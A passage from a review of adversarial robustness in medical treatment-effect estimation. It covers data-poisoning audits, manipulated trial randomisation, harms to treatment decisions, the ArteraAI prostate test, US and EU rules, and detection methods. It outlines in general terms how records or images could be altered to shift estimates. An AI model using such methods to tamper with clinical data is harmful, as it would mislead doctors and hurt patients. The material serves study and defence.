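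To run the audit, the analyst lists records that would pass the usual checks, then sets limits on how many may come from any one patient profile, contributor or site. A program ranks the records by how far each would move the average and accepts them in order, skipping any that would break a limit. Kim proves that this finds the largest possible change in the average if the limits are nested (contributors within sites, for example) and the fitted models stay fixed.

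Kim illustrates the audit with simulated data from two sites, where the true effect is 0.5. Treatment is rare among patients with low values of the single feature x and very common among those with high values. The most damaging additions are treated patients with low x and poor outcomes, and untreated patients with high x and good outcomes. With the models held fixed, two added records make the estimated effect negative. When Kim refits the models after each addition, the estimate stays positive until the fourth. Refitting slows the change because the new records make the treatment look less rare, which lowers their weight, and pull the outcome predictions towards their own outcomes.

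In larger simulations, Kim added 15 records to samples of 1,500, again with a true effect of 0.5, and refitted the models. The median estimate fell by 0.11 when overlap was good, 0.41 when it was moderate and 1.76 when it was poor. Adding plausible records at random instead made almost no difference. The method's "double robustness" did not prevent the estimate from falling. With moderate overlap, it still fell by 0.26 when only the outcome model was correct and by 0.58 when only the treatment model was correct.

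Kim also audited real data on 1,566 people, in which quitting smoking appeared to add 3.40 kg over ten years. Adding sixteen records could lower that estimate by 1.34 kg or raise it by 1.48 kg, about three standard errors either way. Adding 5% more records lowered it to 0.04 kg but didn't reverse the sign. The outcomes in the added records are near the 1st or 99th percentile of the model's predicted distribution. Each record is believable alone, but sixteen are unlikely to all push the estimate the same way by chance, so the audit measures exposure to a deliberate attacker better than to ordinary mistakes.

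The fixed-model version of this audit can't be used to assess individual estimates, because the outcome models don't change and so neither does τ̂(x) for any patient. The whole shift comes from the corrections. A DR-learner would be more vulnerable because its final model trains on ỹ. Kim did not test this, but one record with a score of −40 could lower the estimates for similar patients, perhaps by a lot if there are few of them.

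### Trial groups that look balanced

Readers of a trial usually check its randomisation by comparing the two groups' averages for traits such as age and weight. In *Covariate Balancing Methods for Randomized Controlled Trials Are Not Adversarially Robust*, Babaei, Alemohammad and Baraniuk (2024) looked for the treatment assignments that pass such checks but give the most misleading result.

Two groups with matching averages can still differ greatly. Suppose the treated group consists of 50 young patients without diabetes and 50 old patients with it, while the untreated group consists of 50 young patients with diabetes and 50 old patients without it. Both groups are half young and half diabetic, but they could have very different prospects.

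Babaei and colleagues used the simulated infant health data, where both potential outcomes are known. For each trial, their program chose two equal groups to maximise

λ × (measured effect) − (imbalance between the groups)

The measured effect is the treated group's mean outcome minus the untreated group's. Treating a patient includes their y1 in the first mean and keeps their y0 out of the second, so the program tends to treat the patients with the highest y1 + y0, who have the best general outlook whether or not the treatment helps them. The imbalance term makes the program choose among these patients so that the two groups' recorded averages still match.

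Babaei and colleagues tested two balance methods, the standardised difference in means and Pocock and Simon's method, which assigns patients one at a time as they join. Some well-balanced assignments gave errors of more than six standard deviations, where one standard deviation is the typical error of a purely random assignment. One such assignment had a larger error than any of a million random ones, so chance is unlikely to produce it and the main concern is tampering. They judge Pocock and Simon's method slightly safer, although its average worst-case factor across 15 versions of the data was higher, at 7.9 compared with 5.9 for the difference in means. Both factors varied widely.

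Larger trials reduce the typical random error, but they didn't reduce the worst error, presumably because having more patients also gives someone cheating more ways to balance the groups.

A cheat wouldn't know both outcomes for each patient. When Babaei and colleagues gave the program one real outcome per patient and a neural network's estimate of the other, the average error fell to 1.5 standard deviations, about a fifth of the worst case. If errors follow a normal curve, roughly 13% of random assignments would produce an error at least that large. Even this attack uses outcomes from a trial of the same patients. Before the trial, a cheat would have to predict those outcomes from earlier data, so the practical threat is probably smaller still.

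The error would carry over to some individual estimates. A least-squares regression with an intercept predicts the group's mean outcome for a patient with the group's average features. If the two groups have identical average features and a separate linear regression is fitted to each, the mean of the individual estimates over the trial exactly equals the incorrect measured effect. A more flexible model might correct part of the error by accounting for the groups' different combinations of age and diabetes, but it couldn't correct for differences that nobody recorded.

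### Estimates that jump without an attacker

The attacks above use changes chosen to do damage. *Two Layers of Instability in Causal Estimation* (Bellot, 2026) shows that even an arbitrarily small change in the data distribution can make the output of some standard estimators jump.

When overlap is poor, two nearly identical datasets can imply different effects, whichever estimator is used. The estimator can make this instability worse. Bellot argues that propensity weighting, outcome regression and doubly robust methods all, in effect, pick the best-fitting model and report the effect it implies. If two models fit almost equally well, a tiny change in the data can change which one is picked.

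Suppose one model implies a benefit of 2 points and has 51% of the support from the data, and another implies 12 points and has 49%. A method that picks the better-supported model reports 2, but if the support shifts to 49% and 51%, it reports 12. A weighted average of the two models moves only from 6.9 to 7.1. Bellot proves that such averages are stable under certain conditions, and lists medians as stable too. In this example, though, the median would also jump from 2 to 12, because no model lies between them.

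The theorem shows that these jumps can happen with very flexible models and poor overlap, but not how often. With a simple model and plenty of data, picking the winner and averaging give nearly the same answer.

Bellot studies average effects, but the construction suggests that individual estimates could change much more. The two models in the proof differ by an amount A only for patients who rarely get the treatment. If those patients make up a share α of the population, the average changes by about A × α. With A = 50 points and α = 10%, the average changes by 5 points, while the estimates for these patients change by 50.

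### Why accuracy checks miss the damage

A treatment often explains only a small part of the variation in patients' outcomes, so a model's estimate of the effect can become badly wrong while its outcome predictions stay about as accurate. For example, a crude model of the twins data might give every heavier twin a 16.1% risk of death and every lighter twin 17.7%. Changing those risks to 21.9% and 11.9% moves the estimated effect of being the heavier twin from −1.6 percentage points to +10. Classification accuracy stays the same because every risk is still below 50%, and mean squared error rises by only about 2%, which is easy to mistake for chance.

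An attacker can also try to keep the model's predictions accurate. In the coefficient experiments, Koyuncu and colleagues aimed for the best-fitting model among those that ignore the chosen feature, which keeps the loss of accuracy as small as possible. They measured accuracy on complete, untampered test data. An analyst whose test data came from the same supplier as the training data would have an even weaker check.

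Scoring individual records by their predictive value has a similar weakness. Data valuation methods compare each training record with a clean set and discard the least useful records. In the 2024 experiments by Koyuncu and colleagues, income became significant again in the housing data after one such method discarded 30% of the records. In the wine data, alcohol still looked irrelevant after another method discarded half the records.

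## What a wrong estimate does to patients and resources

A wrong estimate can come from an altered patient record or from tampered training data, but either way it affects a patient only if someone acts on it. The simplest rule is to treat the patient if the estimated effect exceeds the treatment threshold δ:

treat if τ̂(x) > δ

The threshold δ should reflect the treatment's side effects and cost. With δ = 0.2, a hospital is willing to treat about five patients to get one extra recovery. It might set δ lower for a cheap drug with few side effects and higher for chemotherapy. Raising δ spares more patients a treatment that would not help them, but it also withholds the treatment from more patients who would have benefited.

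If patients are treated when their estimated effect exceeds a threshold δ of 0.20, a large error in the estimate sometimes does no harm. A patient whose estimate falls from 0.70 to 0.25 is still treated, whereas a rise from 0.19 to 0.21 changes the decision. If δ accounts for all the harms and resource use of treatment, the loss from a wrong decision is the distance between the true effect and δ.

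In the earlier two-feature example, a small change raised the estimate from 0.10 to 0.25 for a patient who would recover anyway. With δ = 0.2, this patient now gets a treatment whose true effect is zero, a loss of 0.2. The loss is larger for the patient in the opening example. If the original estimate of 0.60 was correct, the drop to 0.10 leaves that patient untreated, and the loss is 0.60 − 0.20 = 0.40.

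The number of patients at risk depends on how many estimates lie near the decision threshold δ. If δ is 0.20 and a search can move any estimate by up to 0.15, it can change the decision for anyone whose estimate is between 0.05 and 0.35. That is half of all patients if the estimates are spread evenly from −0.10 to 0.50. Ordinary recording errors would change far fewer decisions, because most of them move the estimate by much less than the worst-case change does.

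### Four true cases

Papangelou and colleagues classify a treatment as essential, unnecessary, ineffective or harmful, depending on the patient's potential outcomes with and without it. In each case, an error in the estimated effect can cause the wrong treatment decision in only one direction, either too high or too low.

| True case | Outcome with treatment | Outcome without | Right decision | Damaging error | Result |
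|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essential | good | bad | treat | estimate too low | under-treatment |
| Unnecessary | good | good | no further action | estimate too high | over-treatment |
| Ineffective | bad | bad | do not treat | estimate too high | over-treatment |
| Harmful | bad | good | do not treat | estimate too high | direct harm |

Over-treated patients in both middle rows suffer the side effects. Those who would have recovered anyway then recover, so the treatment looks like a success. Patients the treatment can't help may also lose time that doctors could have spent trying something else.

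The treatment rule can't distinguish a patient who is likely to recover with or without the treatment from one who is unlikely to recover either way, because the true effect is zero for both. Their doctors need to tell them apart, since the first patient needs nothing and the second needs a different treatment. If a change to the second patient's record moved the predicted chances of recovery with and without the treatment from 10% to 90%, the estimated effect would stay at zero, but a doctor who read the predictions might send the patient home while still in danger. A test of the estimated effect alone would miss this error. An ordinary accuracy check has a better chance of catching it, because both outcome predictions are wrong.

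Home visits were either ineffective or harmful for the child in the infant health experiment, so the right decision was not to offer them. After the small edit, however, the model predicted a good outcome with the visits. Someone using the model would consider them essential and offer them if it predicted a bad outcome without them, and would otherwise consider them unnecessary and conclude that she needed no further help.

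The four cases apply to individuals, but models estimate averages over similar patients. Treating everyone in a group with an average effect of zero may therefore rescue some patients and directly harm as many others.

### When treatment places are limited

Suppose a hospital can treat only two of three patients, A, B and C, and chooses the two with the highest estimated treatment effects. The model's original estimates are correct for A and B but slightly too high for C. A change to C's record then raises C's estimate further.

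| Patient | True effect | Original estimate | Estimate after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| C | 0 | 0.10 | 0.25 |

A and B should get the places, for an expected gain of 0.30 + 0.20 = 0.50 recoveries. After the change, C takes B's place, and the expected gain falls to 0.30 + 0 = 0.30. Over 100 such choices, the hospital would lose 20 recoveries on average.

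B misses out on treatment even though B's record and estimate are both correct, so an auditor would find nothing wrong in B's file. If the hospital had a third treatment place, B would be treated too, but C's treatment would still waste money and expose C to side effects.

Results would appear to have improved in the hospital's own figures, because the estimates for the two treated patients add up to 0.55 extra recoveries after the change, compared with 0.50 before. If each treatment costs £10,000, the real cost of an extra recovery rises from £40,000 to about £67,000, while the cost calculated from the model's estimates falls to about £36,000.

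Lowering a good candidate's estimate can do more damage than raising a poor one's. If a change to A's record cut A's estimate from 0.30 to 0.05, B and C would get the places, and the expected gain would be only 0.20. An equal error in every estimate would do no damage here, because it wouldn't change the ranking. For example, adding 0.15 to all three original estimates leaves A and B at the top, but it would do harm under the rule with δ = 0.2, because C would then be treated.

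When treatment places are scarce and go to the patients with the highest estimated benefit, even accidental errors do not cancel out. Patients whose estimates happen to be too high are more likely to be selected, so the treated group will tend to benefit less than the model predicts.

### Patients in the wrong trial subgroup

A drug company faces a similar problem when it uses estimated effects to find the patients who respond best to a new drug. In the 2018 subgroup experiment, altered records led the model to include simulated patients who didn't belong in the subgroup and leave out some who did.

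In a hypothetical trial of 1,000 patients, a drug raises the chance of recovery by 40 percentage points for 400 responders and does nothing for the other 600. If the model selects exactly the 400 responders, their average benefit is 40 points. If wrong estimates lead it to replace 100 of them with non-responders, the subgroup's average benefit falls to 30 points.

The drug's label might then recommend it for a group in which a quarter of patients gain nothing. The label would also leave out people like the 100 missing responders, who might not get the drug if insurers follow the label. A smaller average benefit is also harder to detect, so confirming a 30-point benefit takes roughly 1.8 times as many patients as confirming a 40-point one.

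The price could also change. An insurer willing to pay £100,000 for each extra recovery would pay up to £40,000 per patient for the correct subgroup but only £30,000 for the diluted one. Papangelou and colleagues mention drug pricing as a reason to study changes that shift the average treatment effect, but leave this as an open problem and do not measure any effect on prices.

If a company chooses a subgroup badly but then tests the treatment on new patients from it, comparing treated and untreated members will show the diluted effect rather than a false benefit. Exaggeration is more likely when the company uses the same patients to choose the subgroup and to measure its benefit, because some of them will be in the subgroup through lucky results.

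One unusual patient should also matter less in a trial than at the bedside. Drug developers usually define a subgroup by one or two features, as Papangelou and colleagues note, and one record won't much change a rule based on hundreds of patients. But if the model misclassifies a prognostic feature as predictive, the company may base the rule on the wrong feature, which would then affect every future patient.

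### Accidents and incentives

Papangelou and colleagues expect most problems to come from real patients with unusual characteristics, not from attackers. They suggest that if several types of model are sensitive to the same feature, hospital staff should take extra care when recording it.

Differences in equipment can cause unintended errors for many patients at once. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* (Borra, Dey and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of 5,478 prostate MRI scans from 13 European centres. When models trained on scans from one manufacturer or protocol were tested on scans from another, their average AUC, the chance that a model ranks a more aggressive cancer above a less aggressive one, fell by 0.05. These models classified cancers and did not estimate treatment effects, so the result supports the general concern about measurement but does not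 show how much an estimated benefit would change.

The main argument for worrying about deliberate changes comes from billing. In *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (*Science*, 2019), Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues point out that US insurers increasingly use machine learning to check claims, while doctors and hospitals control what goes into those claims. Some providers "upcode", billing for a more expensive service than they performed. Finlayson and colleagues put the size of the medical fraud industry at $250 billion.

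Some of this behaviour isn't clearly fraud. The Endocrine Society, a professional body for hormone specialists, advised doctors not to bill for metabolic syndrome in patients with obesity because insurers would probably refuse to pay. It suggested billing instead for the diseases that make up the syndrome, such as high blood pressure. The codes on the claim would all be true, but the doctor would have chosen them to get past the insurer's checks, perhaps for the patient's sake.

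Finlayson and colleagues also imagine a doctor who adds specific phrases to a patient's record so that an algorithm will approve an opioid prescription. If regulators let an algorithm measure a drug trial's results from images, a company could alter the images taken after treatment. This would be more serious than choosing the wrong subgroup, because changing the measured outcomes could make a drug appear to have a benefit that it doesn't have.

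Finlayson and colleagues do not discuss treatment-effect models, but the same incentives could apply to them. Suppose an insurer pays for a drug only if the estimated effect exceeds δ, and a nurse has taken three blood pressure readings of 138, 141 and 144. The clinic could submit whichever gives the highest estimate. All three readings are genuine, and the doctor may sincerely believe the patient needs the drug. In *FAQ on Medical Adversarial Attacks Policy Paper*, Finlayson (2019) counts a similar practice, choosing the most favourable of several real images, as adversarial behaviour.

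Who gets hurt depends partly on why the estimate is wrong. Accidental errors can raise or lower estimates, while a clinic paid for each treatment has a reason to raise them. Inflated estimates would mostly cause over-treatment and, where treatment places are limited, displace patients from more honest clinics. An insurer trying to save money would have a reason to lower estimates.

Whether a worst-case error could arise by accident also depends on the type of data. Finlayson and colleagues note that the carefully calculated noise that fools an image classifier has almost no chance of arising by accident. Accidents are more plausible in a table with few features. The search on the infant data could change three features, and random errors of the full size in all three would match the worst combination about one time in eight. Both views can therefore be right, since worst-case errors are more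 likely to come from accidents in models that use a few measurements and from deliberate changes in images.

Neither view has a documented case behind it for treatment-effect models. Finlayson and colleagues wrote in 2019 that nobody had yet found a cutting-edge adversarial attack in health care, although cruder manipulation was extremely common. There still appears to be no public report of an altered input misleading a treatment-effect model in patient care or a drug trial. (Attacks on medical language models, such as those that Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, tested, change the advice a model gives and not an estimated effect.)

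The lack of cases is only weak evidence of safety. Nobody has a reason to investigate when a patient recovers after an unnecessary treatment, and when a patient who should have been treated gets worse, the doctor may blame bad luck. Still, adversarial attacks may deserve less attention than more ordinary problems. Finlayson says they are "nowhere close" to the biggest concern about machine learning in health care. His first concerns are models used on unfamiliar kinds of patients or trained on confounded data. He also thinks people are unlikely to use these attacks to hurt patients, since hackers have known how to attack pacemakers for years and few seem motivated to do it.

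### A test for benefit from hormone therapy

Doctors in the United States can already order the ArteraAI Prostate Test for men whose prostate cancer has not spread. According to its maker, Artera, the test combines biopsy images with clinical data to predict whether hormone therapy will help the patient.

Hormone therapy reduces the risk that the cancer will spread after radiotherapy, but it can cause hot flushes, muscle loss and osteoporosis. Most men who have radiotherapy alone never develop distant metastases (tumours elsewhere in the body), so hormone therapy is unnecessary for many of them, as Papangelou and colleagues use the term.

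Spratt, Tang and colleagues (2023) describe building and testing the model in *Artificial Intelligence Predictive Model for Hormone Therapy Use in Prostate Cancer*. A neural network first learned to recognise patterns in more than 2.5 million small patches of biopsy images, without information about patient outcomes. A second model combined these image features with clinical data to score the benefit of hormone therapy. They call this score "delta", but it corresponds to the estimated effect τ̂(x), not the threshold δ.

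The threshold is the 67th percentile of the scores in the development data. Men above it are "model positive" and the rest are "model negative". This cut-off gave the largest difference in benefit between the two groups during model tuning, and it produced groups of a practical size. A doctor and patient still have to judge how much benefit would justify the side effects, because the cut-off does not represent that minimum.

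In the training data, the 1,050 men who had radiotherapy alone came from one trial, and the 974 who also had hormone therapy came from another. Hormone therapy was therefore not randomly assigned among these men, and the model could have learned differences between the trials. Spratt and colleagues avoided this problem in the final test by fixing the model and applying it to a separate trial that had randomised men to radiotherapy with or without four months of hormone therapy. Median follow-up in this trial was 14.9 years.

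| Model result | Men | Metastasis within 15 years, radiotherapy alone | With hormone therapy | Reduction (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 543 | 14.4% | 4.0% | 10.5 |
| Negative | 1,051 | 7.4% | 6.9% | 0.5 |

(The 10.5-point reduction differs slightly from the percentages shown because of rounding.) The 95% confidence interval for the reduction was 5.4 to 15.5 points in model-positive men and −2.8 to 3.7 points in model-negative men. A test of whether the treatment effect differed between the groups gave p = 0.01. The reduction in prostate cancer deaths was 10.2 points in the positive group and 1.2 points in the negative group.

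This is good evidence that the model separates men who benefit by different amounts on average. The model did not identify a group whose overall survival improved more with hormone therapy, though 78% of deaths in the trial were from causes other than prostate cancer. The analysis also used a completed trial from before advanced molecular imaging was common. Artera partly funded the research and employed several of the researchers.

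These results allow a rough estimate of the harm a wrong answer could do. If an input error turned a positive result into a negative one, a man might miss a treatment that prevents metastasis in about one in ten model-positive men. The opposite error could give him months of side effects for little expected benefit. But the men whose results are easiest to change have scores near the threshold. Their true benefit is probably between the two group averages, so the typical loss would be smaller than one in ten.

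Artera's model has since been tested in a similar way with another drug, abiraterone. Urology Times' *FDA grants de novo authorization to ArteraAI Prostate* (2025) reports results from STAMPEDE, a large prostate cancer trial in which some men had abiraterone, sometimes with a second drug, in addition to standard hormone therapy. Among biomarker-positive men, 9% of those who had abiraterone died of prostate cancer within five years, compared with 17% of those who had only standard treatment. Among biomarker-negative men, the figures were 4% and 7%, a difference that could have been due to chance.

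The 2026 review *Advances in Precision Diagnostics and Personalized Therapeutics for Prostate Cancer* calls such studies promising but not yet fully ready for deployment. One reason is that stored trial samples may not reflect how much tissue preparation and scanning vary in ordinary hospitals. That variation could cause accidental changes to the model's inputs.

### What the 2025 authorisation covers

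In July 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised Artera's software ArteraAI Prostate, whose name is easy to confuse with that of the ArteraAI Prostate Test. The authorisation covers only prognosis, meaning estimates of a man's ten-year risk of metastasis and of death from prostate cancer, and not predictions of whether hormone therapy would reduce those risks (FDA, 2025).

According to the FDA's decision summary, the authorised software calculates its results from slide images alone, and any clinical data a laboratory enters only appear in the report. The test that predicts benefit from hormone therapy uses both slide images and clinical data. Artera runs it in its own laboratory in Florida, sells it as a laboratory-developed test, and states that the FDA has not cleared or approved it.

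The authorised software produces a risk score, while the unauthorised test estimates the benefit of hormone therapy. An error in a risk score can still lead to the wrong treatment, and the FDA lists this among the software's probable risks. But the studies the FDA reviewed for the risk score can't establish that the hormone-therapy prediction is accurate or stable.

### What altered images can do

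No published experiment appears to have searched for small image changes that mislead either Artera product, but research has shown that such changes can mislead other pathology models. *Universal and transferable attacks on pathology foundation models using microscopic perturbations* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a single faint noise pattern that can be added to any biopsy image. The researchers designed it against one model and then tried it on others.

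The models classified small image patches into nine types of tissue. The pattern cut the original model's accuracy from about 97% to 12%, which is close to guessing. On two models that weren't used to design the pattern, accuracy fell from 97% to 26% and from 96% to 49%. An attacker might therefore disrupt a model without a copy of it.

The damage was smaller when a model answered questions about a whole slide. Overall accuracy fell from 54.2% to 49.1%, although accuracy on whether a tumour had oestrogen receptors fell from 79.3% to 60.6%. Wang and colleagues conclude that combining many patches does not remove the effect of the noise. Their results support this, but the overall drop is much less alarming than the results for single patches. The hormone-therapy model also combines many patches, so the whole-slide figures are probably the more relevant comparison.

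None of these experiments measured an estimated treatment effect. The noise pattern disrupts the features a model extracts from an image but is not designed to produce a particular wrong answer, so it might raise, lower or barely change a patient's estimated benefit. To move one man across a treatment threshold, an attacker would have to search for a pattern that shifts his estimate and find a way to alter the image file between the scanner and the model.

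### Rules in the United States and the European Union

US device rules treat manipulated inputs mainly as a cybersecurity issue. Since March 2023, section 524B of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has required makers of software devices that can connect to the internet to plan how they will find and fix security weaknesses. Innolitics' *ArteraAI Prostate*, a summary of the FDA file, lists risk management under this section and threat modelling (working out how an attacker might interfere with the device).

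The FDA's order adds requirements that could help with accidental changes. The label must describe situations in which the software may fail, such as poor image quality, and the maker must show that results are reproducible. For ArteraAI Prostate, three laboratories repeatedly scanned slides from 52 samples, six of them close to the border between risk categories. This tests ordinary variation between scans, but the order does not require anyone to search for the small change that would move the result most.

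The hormone-therapy prediction is a laboratory-developed test, so it falls under the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments, a separate set of federal rules for laboratory quality. Finlayson and colleagues suggested in 2019 that regulators could extend those rules to cover adversarial attacks.

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have suitable measures against data poisoning and inputs designed to make a model fail, and it explicitly names adversarial examples. It also requires these systems to cope as well as possible with errors and inconsistencies, which would include many accidental changes.

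These duties do not yet apply to high-risk medical AI. In 2026 the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for standalone high-risk systems and to August 2028 for high-risk AI in products that already have their own safety laws (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*). Medical devices have such a law, so August 2028 is the more relevant date for most of them. The reform also aimed to remove double regulation (Wery, 2026, *IA : que prévoit l'accord sur la simplification du règlement sur l'intelligence artificielle ?*), so device law may cover some of the same duties. Article 15 sets no limit on how much an estimated treatment effect may shift when a patient's record changes slightly, so developers and regulators have to decide how much is too much.

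## Detecting estimates that should not be trusted

A hospital that has decided how far an estimate may shift still needs a way to detect when the current patient's estimate is wrong. It has to do this before the treatment decision, when there is no outcome to compare with the prediction.

Waiting for the patient's outcome would do little to reveal a bad estimate. In the opening example, the model predicts an 85% chance of recovery with the drug and 25% without it from the unaltered record, but 55% and 45% from the altered one. Because of the alteration, the patient goes untreated and does not recover. That result had a 75% chance under the unaltered predictions and a 55% chance under the altered ones, so it favours the unaltered predictions by odds of only 1.4 to 1. A single outcome therefore can't identify a bad estimate, although outcomes from many patients can show that a model is unreliable.

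An estimate can't be checked against the patient's true treatment effect, because that effect is the difference between the outcomes with and without treatment, and only one of them will happen. Detection methods therefore rely on indirect signs, such as whether the model gives very different estimates for nearby records or whether a second model gives a different estimate for the same record.

### Scanning nearby records

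The 2018 work on adversarial patients suggested using altered records as "warning flags" for cases where a model may go wrong. One way to do this is a local scan. It takes the patient's record x and a region R(x) of plausible records around it, for example all those within measurement error. It then searches the region for the lowest and highest estimated effects:

τ_low(x) = min τ̂(x′) and τ_high(x) = max τ̂(x′), for x′ in R(x)

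If the hospital treats patients whose estimated effect exceeds δ, the scan raises an alarm when τ_low(x) ≤ δ < τ_high(x). This means one plausible version of the record would lead to treatment and another would not. The scan can be run without knowing either potential outcome.

In the earlier two-feature example, the estimate was 0.10 and the permitted changes could move it by 0.15 in either direction, so the scan would return a range from −0.05 to 0.25. It would flag the patient at δ = 0.2 but not at δ = 0.3.

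A complete scan checks every record within the perturbation limit of the one it receives. If an attacker's edit stays within that limit, the true record is among those checked, and the scan raises an alarm whenever the true and edited records lead to different decisions. Knowing about the scan doesn't help an attacker unless they make a larger edit.

This argument requires that whenever the region around the true record contains the altered one, the region around the altered record also contains the true one. Suppose the scan allows each blood pressure reading to change by 5%. An attacker could lower a reading of 140 to 133, but 5% above 133 is only 139.65, so the scan would miss the true value. A fixed allowance of 7 points would avoid the problem.

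The search may also be incomplete. A forest's estimate changes only where one of its trees splits, so if the region contains ten splits on each of three features, a computer can check all 11³ = 1,331 combinations. It can't check every combination for 25 features, and a gradient search on a neural network may stop before it reaches the extreme estimates. When an incomplete search raises no alarm, a better search might still have raised one.

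Even a complete scan misses errors that leave the estimates stable throughout the region, as when poisoned training data or unmeasured confounding shifts them all together. A scan can also flag a correct estimate, because the true effect may cross δ within the region, as it does at the sharp border of the subgroup in the 2018 simulation.

The number of patients flagged depends mostly on the size of the region. In the earlier example, a search could change the decision for half of all patients, so a complete scan would flag that half. If measurement error could move the estimates by only 0.03 instead of 0.15, the scan would flag 10% of patients.

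The 2018 experiments used this kind of search on treatment-effect networks and found records that made the networks produce bad estimates. The experiments did not test the alarm, so nobody knows what share of bad estimates it would catch or how many good ones it would flag.

### Similar patients who had the other treatment

Another check compares the model's estimate with the outcomes of similar past patients. A program picks the 25 patients most similar to the new patient from those who took the drug, and another 25 from those who did not. Suppose 22 of the treated patients and 6 of the untreated ones recovered. The difference is 88% − 24% = 64 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 43 to 85. The program flags the model's estimate if it is outside that interval.

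An estimate of 10 points would trigger the alarm and an estimate of 60 would not. But an estimate of 45 would also pass, even if the true effect were 64. Narrowing the interval to 10 points on either side would take about 110 similar patients in each group.

This check helps because a small edit to a patient's data hardly changes which past patients are most similar, so the comparison based on them stays roughly the same even when a network's estimate jumps.

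The closest match overall may differ on the features that matter, as with the substitute neighbours in the 2018 searches. *Localized conformal inference for individual treatment effects* (Delbianco and Tohmé, 2026) reduces this problem by giving more weight to the features that are most useful for separating patients by effect in a causal forest. The paper uses these weights to build intervals around estimates, but a matched-patient check could use them too. On the infant health benchmark, so few comparable patients were nearby that the method used the whole dataset.

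Confounding in the data also biases the check, and a model trained on the same data will probably have the same error. Tampered past records could distort both the check and the model in the same way.

There appears to be no test of how well such comparisons expose altered inputs to a treatment-effect model.

### Disagreement between models

A hospital can also run the record through two models that estimate the effect differently, such as a T-learner, which subtracts one predicted outcome from another, and a DR-learner, which predicts the effect directly. It flags the record if the estimates differ by more than a set amount or fall on opposite sides of δ. If the two models gave 0.10 and 0.55 for the altered record in the opening example, the doctor would know that at least one estimate was badly wrong, but not which one.

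Good models disagree about ordinary patients too, so the permitted gap between two estimates can't be very small. *Conformal Meta-learners for Predictive Inference of Individual Treatment Effects* (Alaa, Ahmad and van der Laan, 2023) tested several designs on the infant data. The typical error in the estimated effect was 0.77 for an X-learner and 1.08 for a DR-learner, in units of the simulated outcome. If those errors were unrelated, the two estimates would typically differ by about 1.3 without any tampering.

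If the models' errors are related, the models will disagree less, and their agreement will be weaker evidence that the estimate is accurate. A DR-learner used to check a T-learner can learn some of the same mistakes if its training target uses the T-learner's outcome predictions. Fitting the two models to different patients, or using a forest for one and a network for the other, would make the comparison more informative.

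Wiedeman and Wang (2024), in *Decorrelative network architecture for robust electrocardiogram classification*, point out that networks trained separately on the same task often learn the same fragile patterns, so an attack designed for one also fools the others. They tried two ways of making networks that classify electrocardiograms (ECGs, recordings of the heart's electrical activity) differ more from each other. One penalises the networks for learning correlated features, and the other gives each network a different band of frequencies from the ECG.

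They then attacked all the networks in a group at once. They scored each group by how often it was either right and certain or wrong and uncertain, which is what a doctor would want from a warning system. On single-channel recordings, combining both methods gave the best scores under the stronger attacks and added only about ten minutes to roughly six hours of training per network.

This is encouraging evidence that disagreement between deliberately different models is a better warning sign than disagreement between several copies of one design. But these networks classified heart rhythms, and nobody appears to have repeated the test with treatment-effect models, where two networks could agree closely on both predicted outcomes and still disagree about the difference between them.

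### Uncertainty within one model

One trained network can also produce many slightly different estimates. Jesson, Shalit and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Causal-Effect Inference Failure with Uncertainty-Aware Models*, do this with dropout, which switches off a random selection of a network's units. Developers normally use dropout only in training. Jesson and colleagues keep it on when estimating a new patient's effect, run the record through the network many times, and calculate how much the estimates vary:

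Var[f̂_ω(x,1) − f̂_ω(x,0)]

Here ω stands for the version of the network that remains after each random selection. If the variance exceeds a threshold, the system withholds its recommendation and passes the decision to a human expert.

The variance must be calculated from the difference between the two predictions rather than from each prediction separately. If three versions of the network predict recovery with and without treatment as 0.7 and 0.1, 0.8 and 0.2, and 0.9 and 0.3, the estimated effect is 0.6 every time. If they instead predict 0.7 and 0.3, 0.8 and 0.2, and 0.9 and 0.1, each prediction varies as much as before, but the estimated effect ranges from 0.4 to 0.8.

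Jesson and colleagues compared this rule with withholding recommendations at random and with a standard rule based on the propensity score, which withholds them for patients who were almost certain to get one of the treatments. In one test they removed the children of unmarried mothers, about half the infant dataset, from the training data but kept them in the test data. The table gives the remaining error (the square root of PEHE) of a version of TARNet after each rule withheld a fixed share of recommendations.

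| Test data | Share withheld | Random | Propensity rule | Uncertainty rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infant data | 10% | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Infant data, unmarried mothers missing from training | 50% | 2.2 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| ACIC 2016, a competition benchmark | 10% | 1.8 | 1.7 | 1.2 |

The uncertainty rule did best in all three tests, and it also had the lowest error for the five other models they tried.

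An experiment with handwritten digits shows how a propensity rule can reject the wrong estimates. Half of the images were nines, and only one in nine of these received the "treatment". The rule could reject the nines because treatment was unlikely, even though the model had plenty of treated nines to learn from. The estimates for the twos were the real problem, because every image of a two was treated and the data contained nothing about their untreated outcomes.

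These results show that variance can reveal patients unlike those in the training data. It may not reveal adversarial examples, because a small edit to a typical patient's record leaves that record close to many training records. The versions of the network also share most of their weights, so an edit might shift all their estimates from about 0.60 to about 0.10 and leave the variance low. Jesson and colleagues did not test the method on altered records, so its success with unfamiliar patients is only weak evidence that it would detect alterations.

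### Intervals for individual effects

Conformal prediction turns a model's estimate into an interval that should contain the truth for a chosen share of patients. In the simplest version, for an ordinary outcome such as a test score, an analyst trains a model, applies it to 99 other patients whose scores are known, and sorts its 99 errors by size. For 90% coverage, the analyst takes the 90th smallest error, say 10 points, and reports each new prediction as plus or minus 10. The coverage guarantee holds even if the model is poor, as long as the new patient comes from the same population as the 99.

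Treatment effects complicate this because nobody knows the error in an estimated effect. In *Conformal Inference of Counterfactuals and Individual Treatment Effects*, Lei and Candès (2020) start by building an interval for each potential outcome. If a child's score is likely to be between 95 and 115 with treatment and between 85 and 105 without, the effect could be anywhere from 95 − 105 = −10 to 115 − 85 = 30. Outside a simple randomised trial, they also weight past patients by their chance of treatment, because treated patients may differ from the population as a whole.

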